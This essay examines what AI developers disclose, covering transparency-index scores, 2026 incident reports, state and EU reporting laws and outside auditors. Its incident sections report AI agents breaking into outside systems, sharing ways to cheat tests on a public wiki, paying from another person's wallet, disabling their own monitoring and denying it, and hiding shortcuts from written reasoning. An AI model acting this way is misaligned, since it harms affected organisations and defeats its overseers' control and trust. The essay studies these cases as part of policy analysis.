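If they are right, the displacement claim reverses the cause for these topics. It concerns bad news on measures that outsiders ignore, but on this account developers went quiet about the environment because people had started to care. Silence works better here than for offensive output because outsiders can't measure a training run's electricity use without the developer's help. Sometimes even the developer can't get all the information it needs. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power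 won't reveal where their data centres are, which affects the emissions estimate.

Attention can encourage a developer to publish results that outsiders can check and to withhold those they can't. A developer has reason to publish its results on sensitive content because critics will test the model anyway. It has reason to withhold its energy use because critics would use the figure against it and can't measure it themselves. Companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model stay silent for a similar reason, since outsiders can't be sure what a silent company knows.

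### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The scores in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reflect little of developers' testing for catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by developers and specialist testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR, because these cover subjects such as biosecurity, which are outside the paper's seven topics. A developer that thoroughly tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and published the results would get no credit for it.

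*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to assess what 13 companies have disclosed about their flagship models. Twelve of the companies published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of its risks at that time. A company that published its risk results some weeks after release would not count.

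Capability and risk tests differ less in how well companies document them than in how often companies publish the results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to rerun their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked, and seven stated the level of risk at which they would take further action or hold a model back. Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results more often because these help sell the product, whereas a published risk could help a customer sue.

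Even a published result can mislead. Developers are tempted to score too low on tests of dangerous knowledge, because a low score makes the model look safer. They can get one by trying less hard to draw out what the model knows.

Suppose a company says it will add safeguards if a model correctly answers more than half of 100 biology questions. The model answers 41 correctly with a plain prompt and 63 with search tools and several attempts. If the company reports 41 without describing the conditions, the score is accurate but readers will wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

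In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers describe evaluations in the documents they publish with a model. It is meant to make those documents easier to judge, and its first version covers chemical and biological tests. Readers can use a standard like this to check whether a developer explained how it got its score, but not to detect a test that the developer ran and never mentioned.

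Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is reasonable, since detailed questions and answers on making a pathogen could help someone make one. But companies can often say something useful without revealing much. Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the index's point for that question, though both cited security or trade secrets as a reason for not answering some of its other questions.

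Tests of a model also miss much of what matters once a company builds an agent on it. An agent can browse the web, run code or spend money, so its safety depends on its permissions and tools as well as the model. The AI Agent Index, a survey of agents already in use, found that developers document the model but say little about the agent built on it. Readers can mistake a model's thorough system card for evidence about the agent. Developers may leave the agent out from habit, because the practice of publishing system cards began with models.

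### What happened when researchers asked

The Transparency Index is the closest thing AI has to a before-and-after test of disclosure, because its researchers have assessed companies three times. In October 2023 they searched for public information on ten developers, who scored 37 out of 100 on average. The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), used the same 100 indicators, but this time the researchers asked developers to write their own reports. Fourteen agreed, and the average rose to 58.

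Much of the rise came from information that had not been public before, which each developer disclosed on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed how much computing power they had used for training, and several made clear that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Nobody forced the companies to disclose these facts, which they already had but seemingly had little reason to volunteer until someone asked.

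The 2024 results are also evidence against displacement, at least while the researchers were asking about all the indicators at once. The indicators fall into three groups: what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The average score rose by six or seven points in each group, and all eight developers in both editions improved. But Bommasani and colleagues found that companies remained secretive about some subjects, including copyright, working conditions and the effects of their models on society.

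*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), run by the Stanford research centre CRFM, reports that the average score fell 17 points to 40.69 in 2025. Most of the drop disappears in a comparison of the nine companies that appeared in both years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
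| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

Their average fell by about 6 points. The rest of the drop came from companies leaving and joining the index. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

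Even the 6-point fall may not mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed 91 of the 100 indicators. They wrote 55 new ones and altered 36, often making them harder. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for saying that its model generates text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have.

Stanford CRFM reports that participation also fell, with 74 percent of the companies it contacted submitting reports in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025. When a company didn't submit a report, researchers searched for the information themselves, with help from an AI agent, and so could miss facts the company would have supplied. That applied to Anthropic and Mistral, so part of the decline in their scores may come from the method. One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses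 that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

The fairest test would compare the nine repeat companies on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues looked at those answers but published examples of companies that now disclosed less, without giving a total. AI21 Labs had reported training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) but no longer gave a size. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power but no longer named one. Meta had stated how many chips it used but now gave the type of chip and the total hours of use instead.

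These examples show that some companies became less open on questions that hadn't changed. They don't show how common this was, because the researchers picked them to illustrate decline. Few concern safety, and none looks like a response to scrutiny of something else. Dropping a supplier's name saves no effort, so the multitask argument can't explain it.

Most of the companies with the largest changes rose or fell across their whole record. Meta lost 8 points on what goes into its model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on its use. IBM gained 12, 6 and 13 in the same three areas. If these companies had been shifting their omissions from one subject to another, gains in one area should have accompanied losses in another. It seems more likely that each company decided how open to be in general, though the areas are broad enough to hide smaller shifts within them.

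IBM's score calls for some caution. Almost all of its answers copy the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out, so the company had clearly learned what scores well on the index. This gives readers more facts and isn't dishonest. But companies get no points for disclosures that the indicators don't cover, such as OpenAI's information on how its models affect users' mental health, an example from Wan and colleagues. They also disclose that CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with IBM and Google, but say these did not affect the scores.

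### Displacement and the other explanations

Llama 4 comes closest to a case of displacement. Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena but published no technical report for the model and said less about bias than it had for earlier ones, which could suggest that it moved effort from documentation to the ranking. But Meta also reported only three of the nine capability benchmarks in the AI Index table and became less open about nearly everything. A company that was only moving its omissions to unwatched measures would have kept reporting the watched ones.

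One interviewee in the study by Reuel and colleagues described incentives much like those in the multitask model, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". These incentives explain why developers rarely run unrewarded tests, but displacement would also require that a developer cut those tests because the rewards for others had grown.

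The same pressures could affect what developers do as well as what they report. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training methods that improved one responsible-AI quality, such as privacy, consistently made others worse, such as fairness. In the multitask model's terms, those qualities are substitutes, so a developer pressed only on privacy might release a less fair model. Nobody has yet shown that outside pressure caused such a trade-off.

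Immature tests explain missing results better for some topics than for others. Privacy and working conditions lack reliable methods, and a nonprofit interviewee said that too few researchers were available to do the work. Immaturity is a weaker explanation for bias, on which outsiders produced 465 results, and weaker still for environmental impact. Google told the Transparency Index that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impacts, but IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water they used for training. AI21 Labs published energy and carbon figures in 2024, but in 2025 it referred to its suppliers' sustainability programmes instead.

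Cost doesn't explain the pattern well, because the richest developers aren't the most open. Universities averaged 0.77 across the seven topics, while companies and nonprofits averaged 0.56. On environmental cost, universities and nonprofits both scored much higher than companies. They may have less to lose by publishing, particularly if they train smaller models that use less electricity.

Fear of lawsuits best explains why developers disclose so little about their training data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A list of data sources could help the next claimant. Developers also withhold information because of competition. Google said that figures on computing power would help competitors work out its methods. Politics may account for some of the decline in reporting on bias. These pressures have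 little to do with whether outsiders are watching benchmark scores.

Customers' demands matter too. Companies that sell models mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on the Transparency Index as companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about them. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so customers' questions are not always enough. Still, the pattern agrees with the results for 2024, when companies often disclosed information simply because they were asked for it.

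Researchers could use existing results from outsiders' bias tests to compare models whose developers reported nothing on bias with models whose developers did report. If the first group scored worse, its developers were probably hiding bad results, as the attention argument predicts. If the two groups scored equally well, a lack of interest or effort would be the more likely explanation. The comparison would not test displacement, because that requires a rise in scrutiny of one measure and not of others.

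The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores on training data in later editions of the index. If the researchers keep enough of their 2025 questions unchanged, they could check whether companies that begin to describe their data stop answering questions on other subjects, such as risk tests or energy use. They could compare these companies with developers that don't sell in Europe, though that group would be small.

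## Incidents, internal use and training errors that only developers can see

Satellites can detect the haze over a factory, and anyone who pays for access to a released model can test it for bias. Outsiders have no similar way to learn what a model did during training, or what the developer's staff used it for before launch. If companies publish bad news only when somebody else could find it, we would expect them to omit the most about training and internal use.

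AI agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised, such as entering a website without permission. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a model ignores instructions or acts in ways its developer would not have wanted. It often happens in training or testing, with no customer present. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code. They normally publish a system card when they release the model, so the public may hear nothing about the risks of internal use until then.

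Mistakes in training are even harder to see from outside. A developer may accidentally reward the wrong behavior, and users of the finished model could not trace its faults to that cause. Outsiders also rely on developers to admit security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work). They rarely hear about concerns that staff raise with managers.

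When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation may notice. But a training mistake may be known only to the team that made it, so a company that reports one probably did not do so out of fear that someone else would.

### What happened in 2026 and who found out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, writes that the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

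For about two months from May, another group of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, describes how two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August. They had no tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems and were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

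Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), the company had known for weeks and kept the incident secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI's statement did not say when it learned of the wiki. The company said it had regarded the episode as a kind of misalignment it had already disclosed.

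In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in the trade publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

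OpenAI began to publish such cases more systematically on 16 September, when it posted six with a framework for reporting more. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | First outsiders to learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models uploaded files to public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unclear | The public, on 16 September 2026 |
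| Agents used the German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Two researchers, in late August |
| An agent breached the Medicare portal | June | Unclear | The Australian government, in September |
| A model made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | The public, in mid-October |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Hugging Face, in July |
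| An automated grader tried to file false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | The public, by 16 October |

Sources disagree about the earliest case. Forlini dates it to January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes uploads in both October and January. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six cases as behavior the company had "observed in the last six months". If "observed" refers to when staff noticed the behavior, at least four months passed before anyone noticed the October upload.

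The wallet case shows that the public can wait a long time to learn of an incident even if the company conceals little. OpenAI disclosed the 26 June payment about three and a half months after it happened, but had known about it for at most about six weeks. It added four cases in mid-October, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

The report on the grader, an AI model that marks the work of other models, came out within ten days. OpenAI may have become much faster, but this case isn't enough to show it, because the list on 16 October included only the October incidents that OpenAI had already found and published. An October incident that OpenAI took four months to notice would not appear until February.

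### Bad news that outsiders could not have found

OpenAI had no obvious need to publish much of this. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six of the September cases came from unreleased models or training runs. Outsiders could not have noticed, for example, that a model invented missing data without saying so, or that models in separate training runs passed messages to each other through OpenAI's own software store.

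OpenAI also published serious cases, and marked two of the four October additions as "critical". On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

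On 13 October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google disclosed a training mistake that probably nobody outside the company had seen. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model's conduct had improved.

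These disclosures are evidence against the simple version of the claim, that a company reports the measures outsiders watch and omits bad news on everything else. Google's disclosure is the less damaging of the two to the company making it, because it supported a policy Google wanted to explain, which was not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's list is harder to explain as good publicity.

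But a long list can still be selective. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a 26 September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. Even if there were only 20,000, OpenAI's 19 published cases would be fewer than one in a thousand. The comparison is rough, since the episodes belong to two companies, one case can include many of them and most may be trivial. But without a count by type and severity, readers can't tell whether the 19 are typical, the worst or the least embarrassing.

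Stan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's conduct before the framework. The company had published general risks, including that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, but withheld specific instances of it. Readers knew that incidents like the one involving the wiki were possible but did not know that one had occurred.

### Whether outside pressure came first

Most of OpenAI's disclosures followed outside exposure or pressure. Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. OpenAI published the framework and the first six cases 12 days after Reuters reported on the wiki. In between, it promised to publish a framework and said it was "past time" to define standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the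 Hugging Face attack, and 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

Pressure that depended on OpenAI's cooperation achieved less. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to the company to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. In 2024, AI developers volunteered many unpublished facts to the Transparency Index when researchers asked, but most of those facts were less embarrassing than another incident involving a runaway group of agents would be.

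In Lyon and Maxwell's model, silence can be safe because activists never audit a company that publishes nothing. But Von Arx and Byrd did not need OpenAI's cooperation to find the wiki, and they searched without waiting for the company to make a claim they could check. Their search made silence riskier for every developer whose agents might have left traces on the public web.

A growing number of outsiders also knew something. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). If each of 100 organisations had an independent 3 percent chance of going public, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 95 percent. A company in that position gains little from waiting. This can explain why OpenAI published the cases that had outside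 victims, but it doesn't explain the cases that stayed entirely inside the company.

Spillover is a better explanation for those. Journalists and politicians were angry about two incidents that outsiders had discovered, and OpenAI responded with a procedure that also covered incidents outsiders could not have discovered. Other developers came under the same suspicion. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also revealed cases in which their models had gained access to real organisations during evaluations. The number of reports may also have risen because companies were finding more incidents. OpenAI says it now monitors all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

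The wiki incident comes closest to displacement. OpenAI kept quiet about it while outsiders were focused on the Hugging Face attack, perhaps because a second scandal would have been especially damaging then. Its staff may also have been too busy. But this counts as displacement only if OpenAI would probably have disclosed the wiki incident had the Hugging Face attack never happened. At the time, OpenAI had no procedure for publishing such cases, and by its own account it considered the incident similar to behavior it had already described. These facts fit equally well with a gap in disclosure that existed before the Hugging Face attack and that the attack made more awkward.

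Some disclosures have no obvious outside cause. In July OpenAI published an account of unwanted behavior by a model that its staff were using, and said it had paused that use to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the company for "telling us about this in detail" but criticised the industry for treating such behavior as a practical nuisance. OpenAI's account appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face disclosures, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the company would have published it anyway. Google disclosed its training mistake after nearly three months of bad publicity for a rival, but no outsider had accused Google of that mistake.

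### Internal use and staff concerns in the AI Safety Index

A company's ordinary rules for internal use and for staff who raise concerns get much less attention than incidents do. The most systematic attempt to collect these rules is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute also sent the companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing, 3 about internal use of models, 6 about outside testing before release and 9 about safety practices and teams.

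| Company | Returned the survey | Grade for governance and accountability | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C− | B− |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D |
| xAI | No | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | F | D− |

The five companies that returned the survey averaged 1.83 overall on a scale where a C is 2, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, which explains part of the difference. More open companies may also be better run. Z.ai returned the survey but still got an F for governance, and the Future of Life Institute says the company has no clear channel for whistleblowers.

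A company's survey answers describe its rules, which may differ from what it does. The reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. They also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely rather than afterwards. In November OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

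The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The wiki incident had begun in May, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about it, so it could not affect the company's B− for information sharing. A graded index depends on what companies publish or volunteer, so a company can get a good grade while a serious incident remains hidden.

Employees can reveal what an index misses if they feel safe enough to talk. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, dated 12 January 2026, bans retaliation and offers anonymous channels, and the company's website says employees have a right to make protected disclosures. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as an example of misconduct. Companies have good reasons to keep secrets, but the public learned that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki partly because unnamed employees spoke to Reuters. They said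 executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Nolan reports it, does not cover executives.

### What developers must now report

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these three sets of rules with the framework OpenAI adopted voluntarily in September.

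| Rules | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only in an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Not case by case |
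| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Between 2 and 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on severity | No |
| OpenAI's own framework | Misalignment | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or longer for complex cases | Yes |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. If a developer discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model, but nobody had yet been hurt, it would not have to report the theft under this provision. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

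The developer decides whether an incident meets these conditions. Agents that share ways to cheat on a test have arguably deceived their developer, but a company could reasonably conclude that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events", and he wants legislators to expand them.

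SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives the state some information about models that the public may not know exist. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, the public sees neither, and the requirement doesn't cover smaller harms.

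The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel. An engineer who works on something else and finds a problem by accident may not qualify, and the law does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist. OpenAI's revised policy is dated less than two weeks after the law took effect, which suggests that legal pressure influenced it, although the company had published an earlier version.

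New York's RAISE Act gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's SB 53, but the laws' definitions are largely the same, so an incident too mild to report in California will usually be too mild to report in New York. The RAISE Act also lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. A developer subject to both laws will gain little by hiding an incident from one state, since it must tell the other. Neither state has to tell the public about individual incidents.

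Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents whether or not they sign. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The most severe incidents have a two-day limit, Nolan reports. OpenAI has signed the code, but The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told regulators before the researchers found the edits.

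All three sets of rules count the reporting deadline from when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI discovered the wallet payment in September, more than two months after it happened, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report before September. Short deadlines may also give companies a reason to monitor less. Dye gives a similar account of why a company might prefer not to measure its own performance. A law requiring developers to monitor their agents would address this more directly than a shorter deadline.

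Most training mistakes fall outside all of these rules unless they lead to serious harm. Google could have kept its misplaced penalty private without missing any reporting deadline.

OpenAI's framework fills some of these gaps, because it covers misalignment that hurts nobody and makes the reports public. Any employee can flag a case, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company adopted the framework voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standard. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and the 6-day and 12-day targets do not apply to its slower track, which will generally cover complex cases involving third parties. These cases often matter most to people outside the company. Some delay is reasonable while a victim repairs its systems, but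 without a final deadline the public can't tell whether OpenAI is delaying for a good reason. OpenAI could also change or abandon the framework without breaking any law.

### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to a company's systems can look for incidents that the company missed or left out. OpenAI began piloting this kind of access in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on publication, conflicts of interest and interviews with employees.

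Reviewers have already published some unwelcome findings. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on the risks of automating AI research. These reviews give the public an outside opinion on subjects that only developers could previously assess. However, both companies allowed the work, and a developer that expected a bad result could refuse.

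In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

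The accord covers xAI, through its owner, SpaceX, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, the other three companies that did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. Companies in the accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits. An auditor who can read the logs of every training run could compare the 19 published cases with the ones OpenAI left out. An auditor who can see only the documents that the company selects would know little more than the public. If the auditor's report stays confidential, outsiders will still not know what the auditor found.
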